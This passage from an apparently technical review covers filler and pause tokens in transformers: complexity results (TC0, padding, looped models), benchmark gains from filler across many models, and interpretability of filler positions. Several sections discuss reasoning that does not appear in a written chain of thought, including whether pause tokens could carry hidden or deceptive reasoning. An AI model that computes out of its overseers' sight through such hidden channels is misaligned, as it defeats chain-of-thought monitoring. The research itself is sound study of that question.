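These counts are for a model in which every blank can attend to every other. In a language model, a blank can attend only to earlier positions, so it would miss some of the blanks it needs to average over. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by using a copy of the whole sequence for each layer, with each copy attending to the one before it. If the 3SUM formula takes six layers, the model needs 6 × 1,740, or about 10,000, extra positions.

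The construction proves that padding is enough for every problem in TC0, but a particular problem may need far less padding than the construction uses. Pfau's small models needed a few hundred dots at most, because adding up each pair of tuples once is enough.

### Does padding add anything that was not there before?

The equality with TC0 doesn't prove that blanks increase what a transformer can do, because a transformer without them might already be able to compute everything in TC0. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves an increase in a setting where the model stores each number in a fixed number of bits, however long the input.

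Pause tokens can represent the gates of a circuit and the wires between them. Two transformer layers simulate each level of gates, the first by copying values along the wires and the second by combining them at each gate. With polynomially many pause tokens, the model can solve exactly the problems in AC0.

Without pauses, the model can't solve every problem in AC0. A circuit of some fixed polynomial size, such as n³ gates, can simulate the whole model, and for any fixed power of n, some problems in AC0 need more gates than that. The proof allows a different model for every input length. When a simple procedure has to generate all the models, London and Kanade could prove a gain only for models with the same fixed depth, and only with more than polynomially many pauses. One example is n^(log₂ n) pauses, which is about 10³⁰ for 1,000 input tokens.

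If the model's precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, padded transformers match TC0, but nobody has proved that unpadded ones are weaker. A proof would need stronger lower bounds for TC0 circuits than complexity theory currently has. So the "strictly" in the paper's title applies only to models with a fixed number of bits of precision.

London and Kanade also tested whether pauses help in practice by training two-layer transformers to compute the parity of up to 300 bits. A two-layer threshold circuit can compute parity by checking whether the input has at least one 1, at least two, and so on, then alternately adding and subtracting the results. For five bits with three 1s, the results are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the number of 1s is odd.

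In an ordinary language model, only the last position of the input can attend to all of it, so the earlier positions can't answer these questions. Pauses added after the input can also attend to all of it, so the model can use them to work out the answer. Without pauses, accuracy fell to chance once the input reached 100 bits. A model in which every position could attend to every other stayed almost perfect up to about 200 bits, and the model with one pause per bit did better still.

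None of the models learned parity from the final answer alone, so London and Kanade also trained them on intermediate results, which differed between conditions. The pause model was trained to predict the threshold answers at its pauses, whereas the ordinary model without pauses was trained to predict the parity of the bits so far. Part of the difference between them could come from these targets instead of the extra positions. The model with unrestricted attention is the better comparison because it had the same threshold targets as the pause model, and the advantage of pauses over it was smaller.

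### Adding depth with loops

Combining a sequence of shuffles is outside TC0 if theorists are right, but it doesn't require a long chain of thought. We can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one shuffle remains. Eight shuffles take three rounds, 1,000 take 10, and a million take 20. A looped transformer can use one loop for each round.

The 2025 paper on padding shows that a transformer with polynomially many blanks and about (log n)ᵈ loops can solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ, which is like TC0 but with circuits whose depth grows like (log n)ᵈ. The blanks provide the circuit's width and the loops provide its depth. Allowing every value of d gives NC, the class of problems that polynomially many processors can solve in time bounded by some power of log n.

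A looped model can decide whether one point in a directed network can reach another in about log n loops, while the known construction with a chain needs about n² steps. If P contains problems outside NC, longer chains can solve more problems than this combination of loops and blanks. However, a chain's tokens have to be produced one at a time, while the looped model can process all its positions in parallel.

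The advantage of chains comes from their number of steps. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), a looped transformer can do any deterministic computation that a chain can do with as many steps as the transformer has loops, and with about log n loops it can do strictly more than such a chain. This is plausible because each loop returns a whole vector at every position, while each step of a chain returns a single token.

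### Which assumptions matter

Proofs like these must specify every detail of the transformer, and some of those details are unrealistic. Merrill and Sabharwal's padding construction assumes averaging hard attention, in which a head attends equally to the positions with the highest score and ignores the rest. Real models use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. If a head must find one position among a million, the small weights on the others can add up.

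Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, checked which of these choices change the result:

| Choice | Does it change what a padded transformer can solve? |
|---|---|
| Softmax or averaging hard attention | No |
| Width of the residual stream | No, if there are enough bits to tell the positions apart |
| Fixed precision or about log n bits | Yes: AC0 with fixed precision, TC0 with log n bits |
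| More than about log n bits | No |
| Fixed depth or more loops for longer inputs | Yes |

Svete and colleagues measure width as the number of entries in a position's vector times the number of bits in each entry. The width has to grow at least as fast as log n, because giving n positions different labels takes about log n bits each, or about 20 bits for a million positions. Real models have far more bits than that at each position.

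Svete and colleagues imitate hard attention with softmax by increasing the sharpness of the attention with the input length. It is unclear whether one fixed model could do this for inputs of every length. But a single, sufficiently sharp setting can be enough for inputs up to some maximum length, so the idealised attention is probably not the biggest gap between these theorems and practice.

Precision is harder to judge. Real models use a fixed number of bits, often 16, which would put them in AC0 for very long inputs. Li and colleagues point out that Llama 2's number format can't represent 257, so the model can't spread attention exactly equally over 257 tokens. But they treat 16 bits as similar to logarithmic precision for the short inputs in their own experiments. So the class that better describes a model depends on how long its inputs are.

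### Can filler support long sequential reasoning?

One can argue from the theorems that filler can't support long sequential reasoning. Filler tokens don't add layers, so a padded transformer stays within TC0. If the usual conjectures are true, long sequential problems lie outside TC0, so a model that solves one must have passed its intermediate results through written tokens. London and Kanade conclude that models are unlikely to use pause tokens for much hidden or deceptive reasoning, partly for this reason and partly because training data mostly shows reasoning as a sequence of steps.

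The argument is sound for a fixed number of layers and inputs that grow without limit. London and Kanade prove one part of it without relying on a conjecture. They show that, at fixed precision, a padded transformer with any given number of layers can solve more problems if it is given some larger number of layers. So no polynomial amount of padding can make up for missing layers in general.

The argument that a model needs a chain of thought is much weaker for a deep model and a problem of ordinary size. Feng's theorem, for example, guarantees that a given model will fail at some input length without a chain, but doesn't show whether that length is 50 tokens or 50 billion. It could be very large if the model combines shuffles in pairs. If each round of pairing took two layers, a 60-layer model could do 30 rounds, enough for 2³⁰, or about a billion, shuffles. A model may not learn this method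 in training, but even He's eight-layer models could follow about 110 rotations without a chain.

Many everyday problems also have far fewer steps than a large model has layers. A word problem with six dependent steps might fit within 60 layers without a parallel method, provided the model has the right operations in the right order. For example, to find the birth year of a president's wife, the layers that identify the wife have to come before the layers that look up her birth year.

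Extra width can help with such sequential problems, even though it adds no layers. Suppose one reasoning step takes five layers without filler, but three when the model can spread the work over filler positions. A 60-layer model could then do 20 steps instead of 12. Or suppose a step has ten possible results. The model could use filler to work out the next step for all ten while still computing the current one, then use the version that matches the actual result. A gain from filler on multi-step problems is therefore compatible with the theorems.

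The limit matters when a problem has many dependent steps and no parallel shortcut. A good candidate is repeated squaring, which means squaring a number r n times and keeping only the remainder modulo p after each squaring. Cryptographers conjecture that, for suitable large values of p, nobody can do this much faster than one squaring after another, even with a huge number of processors. If they are right, no 60-layer transformer could do a million squarings with any feasible number of dots, but it could do them by writing down each result in a chain of thought. The conjecture doesn't apply when p is small, because the model could prepare for every possible intermediate result. Li and colleagues' experiment used numbers below 1,000, and their transformers still had difficulty learning the task without a chain.

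As the number of dependent steps grows and the length of each step stays the same, a model's accuracy with filler should eventually collapse, while its accuracy with a chain of thought should hold up much longer. The theorems don't determine how many steps it takes for any particular model's accuracy to collapse.

The argument also depends on the architecture, because bounds for pure transformers don't automatically carry over to models that mix attention with recurrence. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model in which three quarters of the layers use recurrence instead of attention. A recurrent layer keeps a matrix of stored values and updates it at every token, so information can pass through many updates within a single layer. According to Merrill and colleagues, these layers can track a changing state in ways that a standard transformer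 can't. Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear also mix attention with recurrence, but without a modification that Merrill and colleagues consider important for this ability.

### What the theorems leave out about learning

Merrill and Sabharwal noted in 2023 that if no setting of the weights can solve a problem, training can't find one, but that training may also fail to find a setting that does exist. The limits on padding therefore apply to every trained transformer that meets the theorems' assumptions, but the proof that padding lets transformers solve every problem in TC0 doesn't imply that any real model can use its filler.

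The constructions also build in what a model would otherwise have to learn in training. In London and Kanade's proof, each pause token's position encoding specifies which gate it represents and which wires lead to it. A row of dots in a prompt doesn't provide this information. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the model computes each blank's role from its position, but its weights encode one particular formula. A language model would have to read the question, choose a suitable parallel method, and assign the work to the filler positions, all within the same fixed number of layers.

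The experiments suggest that this is difficult. The parity and 3SUM models both needed training on parallel intermediate results before extra positions helped them. London and Kanade think pause tokens have limited practical use, because a model may need special training and orders of magnitude more pauses than input tokens.

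## Large models that gain from filler without training

Several large language models do better with filler, though as far as outsiders can tell, nobody trained them to use it. London and Kanade thought that blank tokens would be of limited use to a model without special training. The gains range from nothing to about 30 points, depending on the model, the task and the prompt. *Think Fast*, a study from June 2026, found practically no effect of filler across its benchmarks.

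### Counting to 300 before the answer

Greenblatt tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 fairly easy maths competition problems. Each prompt included ten solved problems, and the model had to answer immediately. For comparison, he also let it reason in writing.

| Opus 4.5 on 907 problems | Correct |
|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 45.2% |
| Counting to 300 before the answer | 51.1% |
| Up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning | 90.6% |

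We can express the gain from filler as a share of the gain from reasoning:

(51.1 − 45.2) / (90.6 − 45.2) = 5.9 / 45.4 ≈ 13%.

The gain is also about 13% of the model's starting score, but only because 45.2 happens to be almost exactly half of 90.6.

The 13% figure is rough. A gain of 5.9 points means about 54 more problems solved. If the two scores came from separate sets of 907 problems, the 95% range would be about 1 to 10 points, or 3% to 23% of the gain from reasoning. The real uncertainty is smaller because the model answered the same problems in both conditions.

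The two conditions also differ in length, since counting to 300 takes perhaps 600 tokens and the reasoning could run to 12,000. But longer filler would probably not have closed the gap in accuracy, because Opus 4.5 got most of its gain from the first few dozen tokens, and its accuracy fell when the filler became very long.

Dots, lorem ipsum and five copies of the problem raised the score about as much as counting did. The gain probably didn't come from rereading the question, since only the copies repeat it. It is also hard to think of a specific hint that dots, numbers and lorem ipsum would all convey.

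They could still share a general cue, such as that the question deserves care. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda ran two relevant checks on Opus 4.5, using the word "pause" as filler. The problems were multiplication of four-digit numbers and arithmetic expressions with five to seven nested operations, such as ((1 + 3) − (15 % 7)) * 2, where % means the remainder after division.

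| Opus 4.5, % correct | Multiplication | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | 71.8 | 45.8 |
| Filler after the question | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| The same, with no mention of filler in the instructions | 80.8 | 51.7 |
| Filler before the question | 73.4 | 44.2 |
| Filler after the question, written by the model | 82.0 | 53.5 |

Removing the explanation of the filler from the instructions made no real difference, so the model wasn't just responding to being told that it had extra space. Filler placed before the question, where its positions can't attend to the question, changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction. Both results suggest that filler helps by giving the model extra room to compute rather than by acting as a cue, at least for this model on these tasks.

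In the last row, the model wrote the filler itself. The word "pause" was so predictable that writing it fed almost no information back to the first layer. Accuracy was only about one point higher than when the researchers supplied the same filler, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Older models and chains of facts

The first model to benefit from filler in Greenblatt's tests was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, which fits with the failure of models up to 2023 to benefit. We can't tell from the date which change in training or size was responsible, because the companies that build these models don't publish enough about them.

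Competition problems mix many kinds of reasoning. In a later post, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt used questions that need two or three facts, each depending on the one before. Brauer and colleagues report that 300 counting tokens raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%.

The gain is much larger than on the competition problems, even though the questions look sequential. A large model should have enough layers for three lookups, so the result doesn't conflict with the theorems. It suggests that filler can help on tasks that, unlike 3SUM, don't split neatly into independent parts.

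### Thirteen models on two tasks

Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on the multiplication and arithmetic tasks, with 1,000 problems in each. The prompt contained ten solved examples, which also included filler in the filler condition. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 100, about 200 tokens. For most models, the researchers used prefilling, which means they wrote the start of the model's reply themselves. They put the filler and the word "Answer:" there, so the model could only continue from that point. Three models don't allow prefilling, and the table lists them last.

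| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Change with filler | Multiplication, no filler | Change with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | +11.2 | 71.8 | +10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | +10.7 | 96.0 | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | +8.7 | 61.0 | +4.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | −1.8 | 70.6 | +7.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | +0.6 | 77.0 | +5.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 | +0.2 | 31.5 | +4.3 |
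| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 | −0.6 | 92.0 | +3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | −2.9 | 99.3 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | −1.3 | 69.6 | −0.4 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | +1.5 | 42.2 | −3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, own filler | 61.7 | +30.0 | 65.7 | +7.1 |
| GPT-5.2, own filler | 23.2 | +3.0 | 33.2 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.5, own filler | 99.8 | +0.1 | 98.5 | +1.5 |

The 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 is the largest in the table and the least trustworthy. This model had to write the counting itself, and in about 90% of its replies it also wrote out some reasoning. The researchers discarded those replies, but a model is more likely to start reasoning on a hard problem, so the remaining replies are probably mostly about easy ones.

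Discarding the replies that contained reasoning was enough to raise Opus 4.5's score by about ten points, nearly as much as the whole gain from filler. When the model wrote its own counting without a prefilled answer line, it reasoned in 61% of its replies and got 67.4% of the remaining arithmetic problems right. When prefilling prevented the reasoning, its accuracy was only 57% to 58%. The distortion could be larger for Opus 4.6, which had only about 100 of 1,000 replies left. The scores for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 may be distorted in the same way, and GPT-5.5 also had almost no room to improve.

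Among the ten models with prefilled replies, the three from Anthropic and Google improved by 9 to 11 points on arithmetic, while none of the seven open-weight models improved by more than 1.5. On multiplication, four of those seven gained 3 to 7 points, the two Qwen models did not change, and GLM-5 lost three points. Some of the smaller changes are probably noise. The paper describes its margins of error as 95% confidence intervals, but for 1,000 questions they match a single standard error, so the real intervals would be about twice as wide. For mid-range scores, a change of less than about four points could be chance, although using the same questions in both conditions lowers that threshold somewhat.

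Baherwani and colleagues think that a model needs some minimum ability at a task before filler can help. That would explain why Llama 4 Maverick gained on multiplication but not on arithmetic, where it got only 14% right. But it can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek V3.2 started slightly ahead of Sonnet 4.5 on arithmetic and gained nothing, while Sonnet gained almost nine points. The models must differ in some other way, perhaps in their training data or in how they divide up the calculation.

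### Which filler works, and with which examples

The choice of filler mattered only moderately for Opus 4.5. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds, including prime numbers, digits of pi, US states, colours and strings of random characters. Almost all of them helped, and none lowered accuracy. But the ranking depended on the task. Random tokens helped on the arithmetic task but not on the multiplication task.

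Filler helped Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, less consistently. All 17 kinds of filler helped it count the variables in a short piece of code, but none helped with arithmetic. On multiplication, the effect depended on the number of solved examples in the prompt. Digits of pi and random numbers lowered accuracy with no examples but raised it with ten. The kinds of filler that helped most without examples lowered accuracy when the prompt included them.

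These are the results for 100 filler tokens on multiplication:

| Solved examples | Average change, in points | Spread between kinds of filler (standard deviation) | Kinds that helped, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.9 | 5.2 | 12 |
| 2 | +1.6 | 1.3 | 16 |
| 10 | +0.8 | 1.2 | 12 |
| 20 | +0.1 | 1.0 | 9 |

Without examples, the kind of filler made a big difference, but two examples removed most of that difference. This is plausibly because a row of random numbers confuses the model much less once it has seen such rows come before a short answer. If so, the examples prevent damage more than they teach the model to use the filler, which also fits the small average gains.

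Even ten examples didn't stop animal names from lowering Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy. The word "pause" also lowered its multiplication accuracy, by 79 points, and lorem ipsum lowered it by 90, while dots and counting changed it by less than two. After the harmful fillers, the model wrote very long outputs instead of short answers. Mixing animal names with Fibonacci numbers had the same effect even when only a quarter of the filler was animal names. This is a clear case of a cue effect, because the filler changed what kind of text the model wrote.

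Filler can also help through a side effect of the added text. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) reports that long strings of repeated punctuation improve reasoning scores, and traces the effect mainly to the first layer, where fewer activations stay close to zero. The researchers also saw consistent gains when they shifted those activations directly, without adding any tokens. A model that can benefit this way doesn't need the extra tokens as scratch space. This side effect would explain a gain in a model like Qwen3-235B better than one in Opus 4.5, which needed the filler to come after the question. Baherwani and colleagues found that one of Qwen's small gains remained even when they prevented the filler tokens from attending to the question.

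### Training that did not produce a lasting gain

If some models can use filler, it should be possible to train others to use it. Baherwani and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-235B, first using reinforcement learning on multiplication. At each training step, the model wrote 32 replies to each of 32 problems, with filler it chose before the answer, and training made correct answers more likely. The reward applied only to the answer tokens, but their error signal could flow back into the filler positions.

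The model soon developed preferences. After about 30 steps it had settled on colours, fruits and the NATO alphabet (alpha, bravo, charlie). After 114 steps, its accuracy without examples or filler had risen from 42.0% to 66.5%, so it had become much better at multiplication. Filler no longer added anything, though, as a test with 10,000 samples per condition showed:

| Qwen3-235B after reinforcement learning | Correct |
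|---|---|
| No filler | 73.19% |
| Random numbers supplied by the researchers | 73.62% |
| Random numbers written by the model | 73.30% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. The preferences don't seem to reflect usefulness either. NATO words raised accuracy by 2.9 points before training but lowered it by 1.7 points afterward.

Filler did help slightly on another measure, whether at least one of eight attempts was right. The researchers speculate that a model may use the filler to explore several candidate answers within one pass, but add that more variety between the attempts would be enough to explain the result. The second explanation seems safer, since eight different guesses are more likely to include the right answer than eight similar ones.

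They also tried supervised fine-tuning, training Qwen3-235B to imitate filler from Opus 4.5. They varied the filler, the choice of training problems, and whether the model learned to predict the filler or only the answer. In every version the model became more accurate, but its accuracy without filler improved just as much. The researchers weren't surprised, because whatever Opus 4.5 does at its filler positions happens in its internal vectors, which aren't included in text like "1 2 3".

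Qwen was not trained on anything like the written sums from which small models learned to use dots on 3SUM. Its reinforcement learning was also small in scale, covering about 117,000 replies. Even with 300 filler tokens in each, that is about 35 million filler tokens. Galashov's models, which did learn to use pauses, trained on about a thousand times as many. So the ability seems hard to add with little training, but a much longer or better designed run might still succeed.

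### Blank spaces in small open models

Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, tested much smaller models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They used prompts with no solved examples and inserted up to 8,192 spaces, full stops, dashes, tabs, line breaks or padding symbols before the word "Answer:". On multiple-choice questions, they counted the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so the model couldn't fail by writing in the wrong format.

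These are their results with spaces on the harder ARC set of school science questions:

| Spaces added | SmolLM2 1.7B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.7 | 74.9 | 78.6 | 92.2 | 95.2 |
| 16 | 48.1 | 75.2 | 79.9 | 92.2 | 95.4 |
| 64 | 53.0 | 73.9 | 80.3 | 92.2 | 95.1 |
| 256 | 52.9 | 74.0 | 81.0 | 90.4 | 95.2 |
| 1,024 | – | – | 71.8 | 91.9 | 94.8 |
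| 2,048 | – | – | 25.7 | 92.2 | 36.8 |

The smallest model gained the most, about 10 points here and 12.4 in its best case. Llama gained two or three points, and the others gained almost nothing. With very long filler, accuracy collapsed for Llama and the larger Qwen model, and Llama did about as well as guessing. Jang and colleagues think small models use the extra positions to make up for having few parameters.

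That would be the opposite of what Goyal and colleagues found on SQuAD, where only their larger model benefited from pauses, and it is hard to reconcile with the much larger models that gain nothing from filler. Small models often favour certain option letters regardless of the question. A simpler possibility is that 16 spaces before "Answer:" weaken this habit, which would raise accuracy without any useful extra computation. Jang and colleagues found that filler after "Answer:" did much worse than filler before it, probably because a model that has just read a row of spaces tends to predict another space. They didn't put filler before the question, which would have been a better test of whether it acts as a cue.

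Llama's gain is harder to dismiss because the model also improved on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, from 65.0% to 67.5% with 512 spaces. With about 14,000 questions, that increase is well beyond what chance would explain. Gemma's score on the same questions fell by two to three points at every length tested.

Jang and colleagues also looked for the point in training at which filler starts to help. They used OLMo 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model with published copies from many stages of its training. Adding 64 line breaks lowered its ARC score for most of pretraining and raised it slightly only towards the end. During the later training to follow instructions, the score with filler stayed about one point higher at every stage. One point is about 12 questions on this test, and successive copies of a model make many of the same mistakes, so the agreement between stages is weaker evidence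 than it seems. The harm early in training suggests that a model may first have to learn to tolerate odd text in its prompt, which could be separate from learning to use that text for computation.

### Repeating the question

Repeating the question helps more reliably than adding blanks. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) compared giving seven models a prompt once with giving it twice in a row. They used seven benchmarks, and tested the three multiple-choice ones both with the question before the options and with it after them. Across the resulting 70 tests, ten per model, repetition significantly improved scores in 47 and significantly lowered them in none. The significance threshold was loose (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only about three or four improvements and as many declines.

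Repeating the prompt addresses a problem that plain filler does not. If the options come before the question, the model first reads them without knowing what is being asked, but it can use the question when it reads them again in the second copy. Leviathan and colleagues found larger gains when the options came first. The clearest case was a task they designed for this purpose, in which the prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. Repetition improved the score of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, from 21.3% to 97.3%. The 2SUM-Transform puzzle also gives crucial information only at the end.

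To check whether length alone could explain the gains, the researchers replaced the second copy with an equal length of full stops. Accuracy did not improve. One of their models was DeepSeek V3, which Brauer and colleagues found to gain from dots, so whether it benefits from filler must depend on how researchers test it.

Brauer and colleagues included five solved examples with filler in their prompts. Leviathan and colleagues seem to have included none, and after the full stops they added the line "Ignore these periods (they are irrelevant) and answer the above question", which a model might take literally. The tasks differed too. Most of Leviathan's benchmarks test general knowledge or pose longer maths problems, while Brauer's tasks have short questions with a few hidden values.

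When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, repeating the prompt made little difference, with five improvements, one decline and 22 ties. Models often begin their reasoning by restating the question, which may already give them the benefit of repetition. A chain of thought could therefore help a little before any reasoning starts. Restatement can't explain much of the gain on maths, because Opus 4.5 scored only about 51% with five copies of the problem, compared with 90.6% when it reasoned.

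### Why the tests disagree

*Think Fast* found a small gain from repeating the question once and practically none from filler. The small gain from repetition fits reasonably well with the other results, since Greenblatt used five copies, and Leviathan and colleagues found that three copies often did substantially better than two on their list tasks. The lack of a gain from filler needs more explanation, and the other tests suggest some possible reasons.

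| Test | Solved examples in the prompt | Tasks | Change with filler, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, Opus 4.5 | 10 | Competition maths | +5.9 |
| Baherwani and colleagues, ten models with prefilled replies | 10 | Arithmetic, multiplication | −3.0 to +11.2 |
| Brauer and colleagues, DeepSeek V3 | 5 | Facts, letters, equations | +3 to +30 |
| Jang and colleagues, five models, up to 256 spaces | None | Multiple-choice questions | −3.0 to +10.2 |
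| Leviathan and colleagues, seven models | None shown | General benchmarks, lists | No improvement |

The largest gains from filler in large models come from prompts with solved examples. But Qwen3-235B sometimes gained without examples and often gained little with them, so whether the prompt has examples probably doesn't by itself explain the difference between a ten-point gain and none.

The choice of tasks probably matters more. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that written reasoning added 54 to 68 points on GSM8K and MATH in three models, but almost nothing overall on MMLU and ARC, where the models already did well without it. If full reasoning doesn't raise a score, filler is unlikely to. A broad set of benchmarks can also hide a real effect. If filler adds ten points on a tenth of the questions and nothing on the rest, the overall score rises by only one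 point.

The result also depends on which models a study includes. On arithmetic, the median change among the ten models with prefilled replies was only 0.4 points, though three of them gained about ten points. A study of different models could easily find no gain. The best way to settle this would be to give one model, preferably Opus 4.5, the *Think Fast* questions with Greenblatt's prompt and the competition problems with the *Think Fast* prompt.

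A test from September 2026 was also negative. He and colleagues had open models such as Qwen3-32B write out a chain of thought, then replaced the chain with filler of the same length. On the rotation task, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. It fell just as far when the task was to add a series of numbers modulo 60, which doesn't require going step by step. The researchers had expected almost no drop there. They concluded that the models work through both tasks one step at a time, so filler apparently didn't lead the models to the easy parallel method for addition.

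Published testing seems to stop at models released before July 2026. The newest of these, GPT-5.5, got nearly every problem right without filler, so a proper test would need harder problems. A bigger obstacle is that researchers can no longer use prefilling to force some of the newest closed models to answer without reasoning. They can still put the filler in the prompt, as Greenblatt did, but they would have to check how often the model reasons anyway and count those problems instead of dropping them.

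## What happens inside the model at filler positions

To find out whether a model computes anything at the dots, researchers have to examine its vectors there, so they need a model they can run themselves. Brauer and colleagues did this with DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two open models with 671 billion and about a trillion parameters. They could use the vectors at the dots to identify the facts that a question called for, and they could push DeepSeek V3 towards a different answer by replacing what it had stored there. But on Qwen3-235B, some of the gain from filler remains even when the filler has no access to the question.

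### Four tasks with a hidden value

The researchers chose tasks in which the model has to work out a value it never writes, so they knew what to look for. The last two columns give accuracy without and with filler.

| Task | Example | Hidden value | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 35 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two-fact addition | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 74 and 6 | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
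| Letter position | The last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state | Chandigarh | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | da = 81 | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Kimi K2 did so badly on the original equations that it was given an easier set. The equations matter because the model can't recall the answer. It has to compute 81 from numbers in the prompt while ignoring variables that don't affect the result.

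On two-fact addition, counting filler changed many of DeepSeek V3's answers, though the net gain was only about three percentage points. Of 1,500 questions, the model got 135 right with filler that it had got wrong without it, so it must also have got about 85 wrong that it had previously got right. Some of these changes are probably noise, since almost any change to a prompt flips some answers. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog reported trying DeepSeek V3 and finding no statistically significant gain from filler. A modest test could easily miss a three-point gain, but would be unlikely to miss the 30-point gain on equations.

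On one-fact addition, dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, but scrambled numbers or letters did roughly 10 points worse. If only the number of positions mattered, scrambling the filler should make no difference. Brauer and colleagues think filler works as long as it doesn't disrupt the model. Another possibility is that a scrambled sequence is harder to predict, so each position has less capacity left for the question, but nobody has tested this.

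Kimi K2.5, a successor that Moonshot AI trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing, also gained when the researchers suppressed its written reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 48% on two-fact addition and from 31% to 46% on equations.

### Where the answer position directs its attention

The researchers measured how the answer position in DeepSeek V3 divided its attention among the parts of the prompt, using 100 one-fact additions per condition. Between 70% and 90% of the attention went to the instructions and solved examples, with or without filler.

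Without filler, the answer position's attention to the question peaked at 15.8%, in layer 40. With filler, it fell to 3% or 4% in that layer, while the filler received 13% with ten dots and 18% with 100. The filler positions gave 5% to 12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers. Late filler positions gave about a fifth of theirs to earlier filler. So the answer position mostly stopped attending to the question directly and instead attended to the filler, which had attended to the question.

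Any added tokens take some attention from the others. Models also direct spare attention to tokens that carry no useful information, called attention sinks. Attention weights therefore show where information could flow, but we have to examine the vectors at the filler positions to see whether they contain anything useful.

### Reading the vectors with the logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020). Bharadwaj later used it on a 3SUM model, and Brauer and colleagues used it to turn the vectors at filler positions into token scores.

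For two-fact addition, they considered only number tokens. At every layer and filler position, they counted how often the top number was exactly the first atomic number, the second, or their sum. These are the places where each value was clearest in DeepSeek V3, for the 244 of 1,000 questions that it answered correctly with ten dots:

| Value | Clearest position | Layer | Top number |
|---|---|---|---|
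| First atomic number | The label "Filler:", just before the dots | 50 | 78.7% |
| Second atomic number | One of the dots | 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | The answer position | 59 | 88.5% |

The first atomic number generally showed up early in the filler and the second one later. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. Kimi K2 showed the same pattern, and so did DeepSeek V3 with counting or longer filler. Without filler, the sum was still clear at the answer position, but the two atomic numbers were faint and did not appear at separate positions.

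The model seems to do the two lookups in parallel, at different positions but nearly the same depth, and then combine the results. But the layer where a value is easiest to read may not be the layer where the model retrieved it, so the closeness of layers 50 and 51 is weak evidence at best.

The lens also suggests why the model fails. The researchers added up each number's scores across all the filler positions and checked the top two for each question. DeepSeek V3's top two were the two atomic numbers for 34% of the questions it got right and 55% of those it got wrong. The sum was among the top two for 22% of the correct answers but only 2% of the wrong ones. So when the model failed, it had usually recalled both facts but not added them. The atomic numbers probably made the top two more often in the failures because the sum rarely took one of those places. On questions about capital cities,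 the model sometimes failed earlier, at recalling the city. The city's name was among the top two words for 58% of correct answers and 48% of wrong ones.

Most of this work used models with weights compressed to 4 bits. A less compressed copy of DeepSeek V3 gave almost the same results on two-fact addition. The Jacobian lens, a different method of reading the vectors, picked out the same positions and layers.

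### Swapping the filler between two questions

A model can hold a value that it never uses. Brauer and colleagues therefore swapped the contents of the filler between questions. In one-fact addition, the procedure works like this:

1. Choose two questions that differ in one fact, such as "the atomic number of silicon plus 62" (76) and "the atomic number of tungsten plus 62" (136).
2. Run the tungsten question, called the donor, and save the keys and values that the model stores at the filler positions.
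3. Run the silicon question, called the target, but overwrite the keys and values at its filler positions with the saved ones.
4. Check how highly the model now ranks the donor's answer, 136, among all possible next tokens.

The question and the filler text stay the same throughout the target run. If 136 becomes more likely, the model must be using information about tungsten that it stored at the dots.

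| Transplant in DeepSeek V3 | Pairs | Rank of donor's answer before | Rank after | Model gives donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition, 100 dots | 500 | 96 | 11 | 13% |
| Equations, 100 dots | 409 | 236 | 15 | 6.4% |
| Two-fact addition, first number, 50 dots | 405 | 88 | 18 | 7.4% |
| Two-fact addition, second number, 50 dots | 436 | 90 | about 32 | 2.8% |

Most of the top candidates are presumably numbers, which would explain why the donor's answer has a starting rank as high as 96 in a vocabulary of 129,000 tokens. It probably starts out as just another number and becomes a serious candidate after the transplant.

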